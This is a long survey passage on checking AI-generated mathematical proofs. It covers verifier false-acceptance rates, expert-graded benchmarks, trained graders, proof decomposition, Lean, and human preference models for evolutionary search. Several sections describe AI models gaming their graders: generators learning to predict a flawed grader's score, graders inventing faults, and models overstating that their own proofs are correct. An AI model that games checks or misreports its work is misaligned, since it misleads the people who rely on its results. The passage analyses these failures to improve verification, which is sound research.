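For f = 5%, the chance of accepting at least one bad proof for an unsolvable problem is about 23% after five tries, 40% after ten and 92% after fifty. In the example with 1,000 problems, the filter would accept bad proofs for about 393 of the 980 unsolvable ones after ten tries on each. Even if all 20 solvable problems ended with a good proof, fewer than 5% of the accepted answers would be right.

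The formula assumes that the verifier's mistakes on different tries are independent and that its error rate stays at 5%. Neither assumption quite holds for a loop like Aletheia's. If the verifier has a consistent bias, it may pass one kind of bad proof every time and reject other kinds every time. More tries of the same kind then add little, and the total stays below 40%. But a reviser that keeps removing whatever the verifier flags can end up hiding an error instead of fixing it, which raises the total.

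In the Erdős run, the verifier passed a flawed proof on 137 of 625 problems (22%), leaving out the 63 with technically correct answers and the 12 with ambiguous ones. This rate assumes that the verifier rejected no good proofs. If Aletheia made ten independent tries per problem, a false-acceptance rate of 2.4% per try would explain the 22%. With five tries the rate would have to be 4.8%, and with one try 22%. So the verifier may have accepted as few as one flawed proof in forty, even though most of the answers it passed were wrong.

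The same calculation for Aletheia's other tests gives similar rates:

| Problem set | Problems answered correctly | Other problems where a wrong answer passed | Correct among answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level exercises | about 49% | about 21% | about 82% |
| First Proof, two runs together | 9 of 20 (45%) | 3 of 11 (27%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Erdős problems, any reading | 63 of 700 (9%) | 137 of 625 (22%) | 63 of 200 (31.5%) |
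| Erdős problems, intended reading | 13 of 700 (1.9%) | 187 of 675 (28%) | 13 of 200 (6.5%) |

The exercise figures are approximate because the published ones are only bounds ("fewer than 60%" and "exceeded 82%"). First Proof, described below, is a set of research problems.

When Aletheia couldn't solve a problem, it gave a wrong answer between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the time on every problem set. The share of problems it could solve varied most, and its answers were less reliable where that share was lower. The rates aren't strictly comparable because the base models differed. The Erdős run used a November 2025 version of Gemini that Feng and colleagues describe as substantially weaker than the January version.

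The olympiad score is almost no evidence of how good the verifier is by this measure. Aletheia answered 29 of 30 problems nearly perfectly, which left only one or two problems where the verifier could have made the mistake that mattered in the Erdős run.

### First Proof and the cost of expert grading

*First Proof* (2026) was an experiment with problems that fall between contest questions and Erdős problems. Eleven mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published. They released the questions on 5 February 2026, with the answers encrypted, and published the answers just over a week later. Every problem was therefore solvable, and systems could not look up the solution.

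Google ran Aletheia twice, on two versions of Gemini. Both runs answered the same six problems and gave no answer to the other four. Experts judged four of the six answers correct in one run and five in the other. The headline result of six out of six takes the better answer for each problem, but a single run would have given one or two wrong answers.

Two runs on Problem 7 gave different results. The problem had appeared as open in a book, and the contributors' own solution was unpublished. The verifier accepted the proofs from both runs, but one was critically flawed. The other was correct and differed enough from the contributors' proof to lead to a separate paper.

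OpenAI also entered an internal model and said its solutions to six problems were "highly likely" to be correct. Readers soon found a flaw in one, and Feng and colleagues understand that experts regard the other five as correct. OpenAI acknowledged that people had given the model some guidance but did not say how much.

The table compares these claims with the experts' verdicts. It also includes the verdicts on Siege, a system from a later round that declined to answer half the problems.

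| System | Answers put forward | Experts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, run A | 6 | 4 |
| Aletheia, run B | 6 | 5 |
| OpenAI's internal model | 6 | 5 |
| Siege (third round) | 5 | 3 |

Altogether, 17 of the 23 answers were right. The other six were wrong even though these systems had all held back on problems they couldn't solve. The graders differed, however, as experts consulted by Google assessed Aletheia and the organizers' referees assessed Siege.

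The organizers called the first round an informal experiment and ran the second, from March to June 2026, as a formal benchmark. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from academic teams, one from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, one from UCLA, and one from Princeton. The four systems produced 39 of a possible 40 submissions.

Thirty expert referees graded those 39 submissions double-blind, as for a journal, with two or three referees for each. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That figure combines the results of all four systems, so it isn't the score of any one of them. At least 11 submissions failed, since none passed on the other three problems.

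The referees judged novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and they could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. This is closer to how mathematicians review each other's work than a yes-or-no verdict is. But Adamczewski and Bloom note that the judgements are subjective and that someone must repeat the whole effort for every new system.

The referees' reports can be reused to test verifiers, though. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns them into a benchmark in which a language model must find the errors the referees found. The benchmark keeps only submissions on which the referees agreed, which makes the answers reliable but probably leaves out the hardest cases. It also drops one of the four systems because its proofs contained so many errors. Teams have since trained models to grade proofs, and others convert written proofs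 into a form a computer can check.

### Newer models

By the third round of First Proof, in October 2026, the best systems were solving most of the problems. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt. Referees scored every submission from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine of ten right, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege (built on Claude Opus 5.5) three, and the open-weight system Humanize none. The problems were new in each round, so the rise from seven solved by four systems together in an earlier round to nine solved by one doesn't measure progress precisely.

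In the same paper, a second language model graded the system's results by comparing them with the published answers. This can catch a wrong result but not a bad proof of a correct one, so the paper doesn't count these grades as proof reviews.

Newer models have also solved much harder Erdős problems than Aletheia did. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how many pairs of n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom had earlier criticized using his website as a benchmark, partly because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and easy. He and Adamczewski now describe this result and two others as a watershed.

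Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom selected for difficulty and interest. Five AI systems had up to $300 and 72 hours per problem and had to write their proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The scores may understate the systems' mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof and fail to formalize it.

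No mathematician had to read the failed proofs on this benchmark, because Lean rejected them automatically. Bloom instead had to make sure that the formal statements captured the problems, choosing among existing versions and reviewing the new ones himself. That work is necessary only once per problem, however many systems try to solve it.

Most AI-written mathematics gets no such treatment. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher, because few people can have read many of the manuscripts by then.

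Liu also gives examples of errors that model reviewers missed. In one, three systems running on the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found no error in twelve rounds of reviewing a number theory manuscript. OSVerify, a checking system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, found one while running on an older model. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, it also found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. Liu selected these cases and describes OSVerify as one of his own group's systems, so the examples don't show how often it beats an ordinary reviewer or raises false alarms.

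## Searching over written proofs with a trained grader

Aletheia's verifier only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't show which of two failed attempts came closer. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released openly in November 2025, uses a *grader*, a natural-language verifier that also gives a score. Its developers trained a model to grade proofs the way experts do, used its grades to train it to write proofs, and then used the grades to guide an evolutionary search on hard problems.

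### Training the grader

For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 17,503 math contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a random sample. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. It is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the mathematicians' score.

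Under this reward, a grader can give a bad proof the right low score but justify it with invented faults. These would also mislead a search, since the generator relies on the list of faults when it rewrites a proof. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, which they call a meta-verifier, to check whether each fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating. On proofs held back from training, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model supplied both the reward and the measurement, so some of the rise may come from the grader learning what that model rates highly.

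The second model can catch errors that the grader wrongly reports, but not errors that the grader misses. Its prompt tells it to treat a grading that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious ones. This does little harm while mathematicians supply the scores, because a grader that misses an error gives too high a score and loses reward.

In the last two rounds of training, however, the models produced all the labels themselves. The grader read each new proof several times, and the second model checked the faults it reported. If the second model confirmed enough of the lowest-scoring gradings, the proof got that low score. If no grading found a real fault, the proof got a perfect score of 1. A flawed proof whose error the grader never notices becomes a training example of a perfect proof, and this kind of training can converge on the grader's errors. Shao and colleagues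 say that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgement, but they give no figures.

### Rewarding the generator for judging itself

The generator writes a proof and then grades it. Without special training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues addressed this with the following reward, which applies when the answer has the required format:

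R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the trained grader's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is a rating of the generator's self-criticism. If m is 1, the rewards are:

| Grader's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof fails than for claiming that it works, but a better proof always gets a higher reward than a worse one described honestly. The generator therefore maximizes its reward by finding and fixing its own mistakes before it answers.

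The weakness is that s comes from the grader, not a mathematician, so the generator learns to predict the grader's score. If the grader misses an error and gives the proof a 1, a generator that also misses it gets a reward of 1.00, while one that detects the error and scores itself 0.5 gets at most 0.88.

### The search

For the hardest problems, the same model writes, grades and rewrites proofs. It starts with a pool of 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times. The average of 64 grades can take 129 values, so the search can distinguish between failed proofs much more finely than Aletheia can.

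In each round, the system selects the 64 proofs with the highest averages and pairs each one with eight of its gradings, chosen at random but with priority for those that report faults. For each pair, the model reads the proof and the criticisms and writes a new version, which makes up to 512 new proofs per round. The new proofs join the pool, and the process repeats for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 gradings.

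If every new proof also gets 64 gradings, a full run produces about 8,000 proofs and more than half a million gradings for one problem. FunSearch drew about twice that many samples for the cap set problem, but it could check each one with a short program.

Requiring 64 passes is strict. Suppose a proof contains an error that each grading misses 90% of the time. If the gradings are independent, all 64 will miss it only about 0.12% of the time. But if all 8,000 or so proofs contained such an error, about ten would still get through, which is the same problem of repeated false acceptance that Aletheia had. Repeated grading also doesn't help with errors that the grader always misses.

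### Contest results

Shao and colleagues had mathematicians assess the highest-scoring proofs for three contests:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score is 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. Shao and colleagues don't name the mathematicians or say whether they were independent of DeepSeek. All three contests took place before the model's release, so its training data may have included some of the solutions.

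DeepSeek's own experts also graded its model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench. The model did better than Google's Deep Think on the basic set and was competitive on the advanced one, though different people graded Deep Think's proofs.

Human grading makes these results much stronger evidence than two other comparisons in the paper. On 91 in-house problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category, but its own grader assigned the scores. The same grader was used to measure how much repeated rewriting improved proofs for the 2024 olympiad shortlist. The model had been trained to score well with this grader, so neither result is a held-out check.

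The proof of every fully solved contest problem passed all 64 gradings, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. These results are encouraging, but the three contests include only four problems that the model didn't fully solve. As with Aletheia's olympiad score, that is weak evidence of how often the grader would accept a bad proof of an open problem.

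### What a grader's accuracy measures

A grader can score well on a test without following the mathematics. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* with a one-line rule. It calls a proof right only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the text contains three hyphens in a row. On a public collection of human-graded proofs, this rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which write more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with three hyphens.

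The human labels in that collection are also only about 90% accurate. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, agreed with them 88% of the time when it took a majority vote over eight gradings, so a better grader could hardly score higher on this test.

For a fairer test, Mahdavi and colleagues took 19 hard problems with whole-number answers and collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers for each, so knowing the topic or which model wrote a solution doesn't help a grader. They then trained Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model, to match human labels on proofs. Its precision (the share of accepted proofs that are correct) rose from 23% to 54% on a separate set of contest proofs, but only from 60% to 63% on the balanced set, a gain within the variation between runs.

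Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model learned to spot signs of bad style, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated without reasoning better about the mathematics. The result doesn't carry over directly to DeepSeekMath-V2, which went through several rounds of training and used a second model to check its grader's criticisms. But Shao and colleagues trained their grader on human scores in much the same way and report no comparable test.

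The prompt's wording also changes the result. On the contest proofs, GPT-OSS-120B accepted 99% of the correct ones with a moderate prompt, but only 46% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt that demanded rigorous justification for every step, 94% of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model rejected more than half of the correct ones. A search that stops at the first accepted proof needs the strict prompt, but one that ranks proofs can use the moderate one as long as good proofs tend to score higher than bad ones.

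### How much more sampling helps

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested how well a grader picks the best of several proofs. On 60 problems with eight proofs each, its choices improved as they averaged up to about 32 gradings per proof, then levelled off. The earlier model of noise and bias predicts this pattern. Combining several judges generally did no better than using the best judge alone.

Comparing every pair of proofs in a tournament worked about as well as averaging grades. Neither method was consistently better, and one of the test sets had only 29 problems, so each problem was worth more than three percentage points.

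Both methods need many model calls when there are many candidates. Grading 256 proofs 32 times each would take 8,192 calls, and comparing every pair would take 32,640. Mahdavi and colleagues instead ran a knockout tournament to reduce the 256 proofs to 16, then graded each of those 32 times, which takes 240 comparisons and 512 gradings, or 752 calls. On one problem from the 2025 US olympiad that was barely within GPT-OSS-120B's ability, this combination selected a correct proof half the time, while a tournament without the extra sampling never did. On final-answer problems, the combination matched or beat a tournament alone.

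DeepSeekMath-V2 grades each proof 64 times, well past the point where averaging stopped helping in these tests, so the last 32 gradings may add little to its ranking of proofs. They still matter for its stopping rule, because a single objection out of 64 blocks a proof. Mahdavi and colleagues found that the grader often caught the mistake in at least one attempt, which would be lost in an average or a majority vote. When they had the model compare its own gradings and choose the best, precision on the contest proofs rose from 46% to 54%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 99% to 91%.

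More votes don't always help, though. GPT-5, then OpenAI's strongest model, graded 48 critically flawed proofs of two very hard olympiad problems and accepted seven. Taking the majority vote of five gradings or adding a correct solution to the prompt didn't fix this. The mistakes were therefore mostly bias, even though a much weaker model had written the proofs.

### Finding the wrong step

A grader can reach the right verdict on a whole proof for the wrong reason, so some tests require graders to judge every step. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems from three leading models. Human experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or depended on an earlier mistake, and found that 42% were wrong.

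Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders and published two averages of each one's success rates on right and wrong steps. From these averages, one can recover the rates themselves:

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

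The graders differ mainly in how many errors they catch. The weakest accept almost every proof, so they score very well on correct proofs but are nearly useless as a filter.

Longer reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's combined score from 61 out of 100 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 quick gradings from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so several quick readings can't replace a careful one.

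Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own solutions than in those of the other models. GPT-5 also had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, so they may just be subtle. Still, the result is a reason for caution about systems like DeepSeekMath-V2 that use one model to both write and grade proofs.

### Newer graders

*TCS-BENCH* (2026), a set of 300 proof tasks in theoretical computer science, provides evidence for using a different model as the grader. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its gradings were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so unanimity did little to separate its good proofs from its bad ones. Criticisms from another model separated them well, with an AUC between 0.854 and 0.896 (guessing gives 0.5). A stopping rule like DeepSeekMath-V2's might therefore gain more from a second model than from more gradings by the first.

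Smaller models remain poor at rejecting bad proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) counts a verdict as right only if the grader also agrees with the experts on the reasons and the location of the error. On this measure, GPT-OSS-120B scored above 95% on valid proofs and 32% on invalid ones. Graders score considerably higher when only the verdict counts, because they often reject a bad proof for an error that isn't there. DeepSeek's second model was supposed to correct this fault. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes trying three smaller graders, including GPT-OSS-120B, and dropping them because they were inaccurate or favoured certain models' proofs. In an evolutionary search, such favouritism would select for one model's habits.

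In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), low-cost models graded proofs as accurately as leading ones when they had a known correct proof for comparison. This fits contests and benchmarks, but open problems, where a search would be most valuable, have no reference solution.

Graders have room to improve even on olympiad problems. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) compares 20 models' grades with expert grades on the 2025 US olympiad. It also introduces a grader that treats choosing a score as a series of trials among the possible scores. This grader's error was 14% lower than the previous best method's.

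### Breaking a proof into blocks

Graders might catch more errors if proofs were easier to check. Formal proofs are easy to check partly because each piece states exactly what it assumes and what it proves. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, which appeared in May 2026, carries this structure over to ordinary prose. It works in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and an argument in plain language, along with any other blocks it uses. The blocks can't depend on each other in a circle. The model can also compare its rewrite with the original and repair any differences.
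2. The model checks each block in a separate call, taking the conclusions of the blocks it uses as given.
3. Another call reads all the objections and decides which are serious, since the checks also turn up typos and harmless ambiguities.
4. The system repeats the process several times and rejects the proof if any run rejects it.

In one proof for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, an early proposition shows that a set S can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as showing that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. The slip is easy to miss in a long proof, but here the exact proposition appears next to the block that makes the claim, and the checker caught the mismatch.

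The method uses only language models, so all the judgements can still be wrong. But it improved on asking a model to check the original text directly in three tests:

| Test | Checking the original | Checking blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify, eight runs | About 90% of wrong steps caught | About 90% caught, with 28% fewer false alarms per proof |
| 100 research papers with 109 known errors, eight runs | Roughly 40% of errors missed | Roughly 40% missed, though somewhat fewer |
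| First Proof, one run | 54% of errors found | 66% of errors found |

The authors had posted corrections to the research papers, so the errors are real ones that at least one mathematician overlooked. The First Proof test used GPT-5.5 and the referees' reports on the project's second batch. The two methods found 66% and 54% of the errors in those reports. Their precision was almost the same (0.77 and 0.76), so about three quarters of the errors they reported were ones the referees had found. But the test has only 16 proofs with 24 errors, so the improvement is about three errors, and GPT-5.5 also decided which reported errors matched the referees'.

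Additional runs raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71% when the grader read blocks, but hardly at all when it read the original text. A grader seems to miss the same errors each time it reads the same text, so changing the text can help more than running the grader again.

Splitting a proof into steps doesn't help by itself. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B divide proofs into steps and accept a proof only if every step passed. Precision rose from 74% to 89%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 79% to 36%, probably because one false objection was enough to reject a proof. Pseudo-formalization is meant to avoid this by giving every block its full premises and filtering out minor objections. In the paper's own tests on Hard2Verify, checking each original step separately did worse than the full method.

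The translation adds a source of error, because the model might fill a gap while rewriting the proof and produce sound blocks from an unsound original. For a search, it may be easier to have the generator write proofs as blocks from the start, which *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* suggests as future work.

### What a Lean check settles

When a proof is fully converted to a proof assistant such as Lean, no grader has to judge the proof itself. Lean checks every inference mechanically, so the proof's style, length and confidence make no difference. Repeated attempts cannot get an invalid proof accepted unless they exploit a bug in the software. However, many areas of modern research lack the formal libraries needed for conversion, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* estimates that formalizing research mathematics takes months or years of expert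 effort, even with substantial help from AI.

Jiang and colleagues explain that when Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the stated axioms and the version of the library used. A human reader must still check that the statement expresses the intended problem, since a misplaced condition can make a theorem trivial. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes to serve as counterexamples.

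The Erdős problem about density that Adamczewski and Bloom discussed in 2026 is a less obvious case. Density measures how much of the whole numbers a set takes up, but mathematicians define it in several ways. Suppose a set consists of blocks of consecutive numbers, and both the blocks and the gaps between them grow very quickly. The set can contain almost all the numbers up to the end of a block, but almost none of the numbers up to the start of the next. Its upper density is then 1 and its lower density is 0, so a statement can be true for one definition and false for the other.

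Lean could correctly accept both the AI system's disproof of one reading of the problem and its proof of another, but only someone who knows the problem's history can tell which reading Erdős intended.

Language models can help with this step too. Jiang and colleagues describe FormalAlign, a trained model that scores how well a formal statement matches the original wording. They say it may reduce the work of human reviewers but doesn't establish that the two statements mean the same thing. A search that relied on such a score would again depend on a substitute evaluator. The evaluator would judge a single statement instead of a whole proof, but the search could still favour translations that make the problem easier.

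## People as the scorer: from breeding images to learned preferences

Computer scientists used people as scorers long before language models could do the job. In *interactive evolutionary computation*, the computer shows a person a small batch of candidates, the person picks the ones they like, and the computer combines and alters those to make the next batch. The field grew out of Biomorphs, a program the biologist Richard Dawkins described in 1986. It drew insect-like figures and let the user choose which would have offspring. Zhao and colleagues present MADE, their checklist-based search, as an automated version of the same idea.

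Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers on the method, with uses from computer graphics to fitting hearing aids. In one project, three professional tasters steered a search over mixtures of five kinds of coffee bean until they couldn't tell the blend from the target coffee. In another, the method helped beginners light a computer-generated scene but didn't help experienced designers. Takagi points out that such searches have an easier target than most, because any result the user can't distinguish from the ideal is good enough.

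### How Picbreeder worked

In August 2007, researchers at the University of Central Florida opened Picbreeder, a website that let strangers breed pictures together. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes the site's design and first three years.

Each picture comes from a small network of mathematical functions. For every point, the network takes the coordinates and the distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Sine functions produce repeating patterns, and bell curves produce symmetrical ones. The networks start simple, and mutations add functions and connections or change the strength of existing connections. Random networks draw smooth shapes that rarely look like anything in particular.

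A user sees 15 pictures and selects one or more to get 15 new ones based on them. The user gives no scores and needs no goal. Once a picture seems good enough, the user publishes it, and anyone else can *branch* it, which means continuing its evolution while leaving the original unchanged. In one case, getting from a random start to a landscape took a user 40 generations. Branching from a finished landscape to a different one took only 14, because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

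Branching let a search run for far more generations than one person would have the patience for. By August 2010, users had made over 155,000 selections and published more than 7,500 pictures. The average picture took about 20 generations in its own session but 151 in total, counting the sessions it branched from. Only about 2% of the 763 top-rated pictures had needed 20 generations or fewer.

Picbreeder also let people who disagreed follow separate branches, which avoided a problem with pooled votes. The Living Image Project, a similar website, bred a new generation after every 300 public votes. In 14 months it collected 8,346 votes and got through 25 generations, and voters who wanted different pictures had no way to coordinate.

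Longer evolution didn't reliably produce pictures that people liked more, though. The correlation between a picture's total number of generations and its average rating was only 0.088. The ratings are weak evidence, since pictures received an average of 1.37 each, and ten users published more than half of the top-rated pictures. Secretan and colleagues also say that the method can't match expert artists. The site kept growing slowly. In his slides *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users after seven years.

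### Evolving the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder pictures again. They used the same kind of networks and the same mutations, but replaced the person with a formula that scored each candidate by its similarity to the target picture. They did 20 runs per target, each with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

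| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shape | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The formula measured similarity well enough. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple shape, leaving only five numbers to tune, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. But the ancestors of a picture often look nothing like it. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users had kept these images because they liked them, while a search for a skull would have discarded them. Even the successful runs built the crescent from about 20 functions, compared with seven in the original, because they had matched the target bit by bit.

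The experiment is mainly evidence against scoring early candidates by their resemblance to a distant goal, whether a person or a formula does the scoring. It doesn't show that people score better than formulas. Woolley and Stanley say that a person who set out to breed the skull from scratch would almost certainly fail too. A failed run for the skull examined 4.5 million pictures, while the skull's own lineage on Picbreeder involved only about 1,100, but that lineage is one of thousands. The site's users made 155,000 selections from 15 pictures each, so they saw roughly 2.3 million pictures altogether, and the skull was one of many things that could have turned up. Picbreeder's approach suits people who would be happy with any interesting picture, but it's not much use to someone who needs a particular theorem proved.

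### The cost of human judgement

The main limit on interactive evolution is user fatigue. Takagi puts the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations, and the number of candidates per generation is limited to what fits on a screen or, for sounds, what the user can remember.

In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) asked nine students to breed virtual soft robots that moved "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". Each student made 30 choices per generation for 20 generations, or 600 in total. Most found the task interesting but felt burdened by the repetition, and they tended to report more fatigue and less concentration afterwards.

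A search with a language model can easily produce 10,000 candidates. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 83 hours, or two full working weeks, to judge them all. Having three people judge each candidate, to reduce noise, raises the total to 250 hours. Ranking all the candidates by pairwise comparison would take at least 118,000 comparisons, or nearly 1,000 hours at the same pace, even if the person never made an inconsistent choice.

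Simpler questions reduce the burden on people a little. Takagi describes tests in which a five- or seven-level scale tired people significantly less than a 100-level one. The coarser scores slowed the search noticeably only after dozens or hundreds of generations, when a human user would have stopped anyway. To save more time, people have to look at fewer candidates.

### Filtering with a model first

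A judge can score all the candidates and pass only the best to a person. The doctors who chose among Co-Scientist's drug proposals and the mathematicians who read Aletheia's proofs both worked from shortlists like this.

The earlier normal model gives an idea of how well this can work. Suppose a judge agrees with a person on 65% of pairs, which is typical of the models in Ideation Arena and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. The table gives the expected quality of the best of 10,000 candidates on the person's own scale, in standard deviations above average.

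| Method | Human time | Quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the winner | None | 1.7 |
| Person reads 200 at random | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2.7 |
| Person reads the judge's top 200 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3.6 |
| Person reads all 10,000 | 83 hours | 3.9 |

So even a mediocre judge is a good filter. In 2% of the time, the person gets most of the benefit of reading every candidate. These figures assume that the judge's errors are spread evenly. If it consistently marks down one kind of candidate, such as unconventional ideas, the person will never see the good ones of that kind. Showing the person a few low-scoring candidates is a quick way to check for this.

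### Asking only for comparisons that matter

An evolutionary search needs only the candidates that should become parents, so the order of the rest doesn't matter. Suppose that the person has 200 shortlisted candidates and the search needs the best 15. The person first compares each new candidate with the weakest of the current 15 and rejects it if it loses. If it wins, up to four more comparisons find its place. With the candidates in random order, this takes about 380 comparisons, or a little over three hours. Ranking all 200 would take at least 1,245 comparisons, or more than ten hours.

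A statistical ranking such as Elo can similarly reduce the number of comparisons needed, because a comparison reveals most when its result is hard to predict. If one candidate is rated 400 points above another, it should win 91% of the time, so a win barely changes the ratings. By the usual statistical measure (the variance of the outcome), this comparison carries about a third as much information as one between equally rated candidates. However, people find the closest comparisons hardest, so their answers will be less consistent. And if the two candidates are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the search keeps.

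### Fitting a model to human choices

The third way to save time is to train a *preference model* on a few hundred human choices and use it to score everything else, as in Google Cloud's conjoint recipe. Three hundred comparisons at 30 seconds each take two and a half hours.

Learning to predict people's scores is an old idea. Takagi describes searches that generated 200 candidates, predicted the user's scores from the candidates' similarity to those the user had already rated, and showed only the best ten. In another project, people shone a light at a robot whenever it misbehaved. The system used this feedback to model their preferences and continued the search without them. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, similarly used predicted scores to design parts for micromachines.

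Most current preference models work with comparisons. The model describes each candidate by a list of features, x₁, x₂ and so on, which can be measurements or numbers from a neural network. It gives the candidate a score, u, by adding up the features with a weight on each:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The probability that a person prefers A to B then depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)))

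This is the Elo formula on a different scale. An Elo rating is specific to one candidate and requires comparing that candidate with others first, whereas the weights apply to any candidate with measurable features.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. All the weights start at zero. For each choice, the computer works out the probability p that the model gave to the person's pick, then changes each weight by

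step size × (1 − p) × (winner's feature − loser's feature)

It goes through the choices repeatedly until the weights settle, usually pulling them slightly towards zero so that the model doesn't learn from coincidences.

For example, suppose pictures have two features, symmetry and detail. The person prefers picture A (symmetry 0.9, detail 0.2) to picture B (0.4, 0.6). The weights are still zero, so p is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the weight for symmetry becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the weight for detail becomes 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.20. Picture A now scores 0.185 and B scores −0.02, so the predicted chance that A wins is 55%. A new picture with symmetry 1.0 and detail 0.1 would score 0.23, higher than either, although nobody has looked at it.

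### Why preference models go wrong as the search moves on

A preference model is meant to score candidates that nobody has seen, but its scores become less reliable the more those candidates differ from the ones people compared. Suppose people compare posters with headings between 10 and 20 points high and usually prefer larger ones, choosing 20 points over 10 about 88% of the time. A model with heading size as its only feature learns a weight of 0.2 per point. If the search then tries 60-point headings, the model predicts that people will prefer them to 20-point ones 99.97% of the time. People may dislike anything above 30 points, but the model could not have learned this from comparisons that stopped at 20.

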